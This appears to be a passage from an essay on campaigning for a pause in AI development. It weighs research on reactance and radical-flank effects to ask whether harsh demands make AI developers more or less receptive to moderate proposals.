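Campaigners don't have to agree on one tone, and developers will probably hear from harsh and moderate groups anyway. Psychologists have found that an earlier harsh message can make people either more or less receptive to a later message.

Schumpe, Bélanger and Nisa (2020), in *The reactance decoy effect*, found that a message can become more persuasive if it follows one that arouses reactance. People direct their resistance at the first message, the decoy, and so feel less need to assert themselves when they read the second. If this works for AI, a developer who has just rejected a demand for a permanent ban might be more open to a temporary, coordinated pause.

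Jason Siegel and Benjamin Rosenberg found the opposite in *The reactive spiral* (2024). In their study, 130 participants completed a writing task that either aroused reactance or didn't, then read about a policy that would restrict their choices a lot or a little. When the restriction was large, participants already experiencing reactance felt angrier and more threatened, and disliked the policy more. The two groups didn't differ significantly in whether they intended to complain to the university president.

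The writing task had this effect even when it didn't concern the policy. A developer angry about something else, such as a dispute with a manager, might therefore react worse to a letter about AI.

The two findings may be compatible. A decoy should help if rejecting the first message relieves people's reactance, but a spiral should begin if they are still angry when the second arrives. The second message probably matters too, since Siegel and Rosenberg found the spiral with a severe restriction. A decoy might therefore help when a moderate proposal follows it, while a second harsh demand might make people angrier.

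The events of 2026 fit this explanation, but they also fit others. Rejecting Sanders's demand for a pause might have made it easier for Altman and Amodei to support slower progress the next month, but Amodei had already signed the July statement.

A researcher could test the venting explanation by showing developers a harsh letter and then a moderate one. Half of them would write a reply to the harsh letter before reading the moderate one, and half would not. A third group would read only the moderate letter. If venting makes the difference, the developers who wrote a reply should be less angry at the moderate letter than those who read both without replying.

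Sociologists have studied whether radical groups in a protest movement help or harm moderate ones. In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg reported two experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Support for a moderate group rose when another group in the same movement used radical tactics, such as destroying property. The moderate group seemed less radical by comparison, although its description was the same. A radical agenda alone didn't have this effect, so campaigners who only demand a permanent ban on AI might not make a temporary pause look more reasonable.

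Markus Ostarek and colleagues found a similar pattern after a real protest. They surveyed people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group.

Both studies measured the reactions of the general public, not of people whose work the protesters wanted to stop. Voters might see a moderate AI campaign as a sensible alternative to a radical one, while developers might see both as attempts to end their work. A radical protest could therefore increase public support for a pause and also make developers more hostile to everyone who asks for one.
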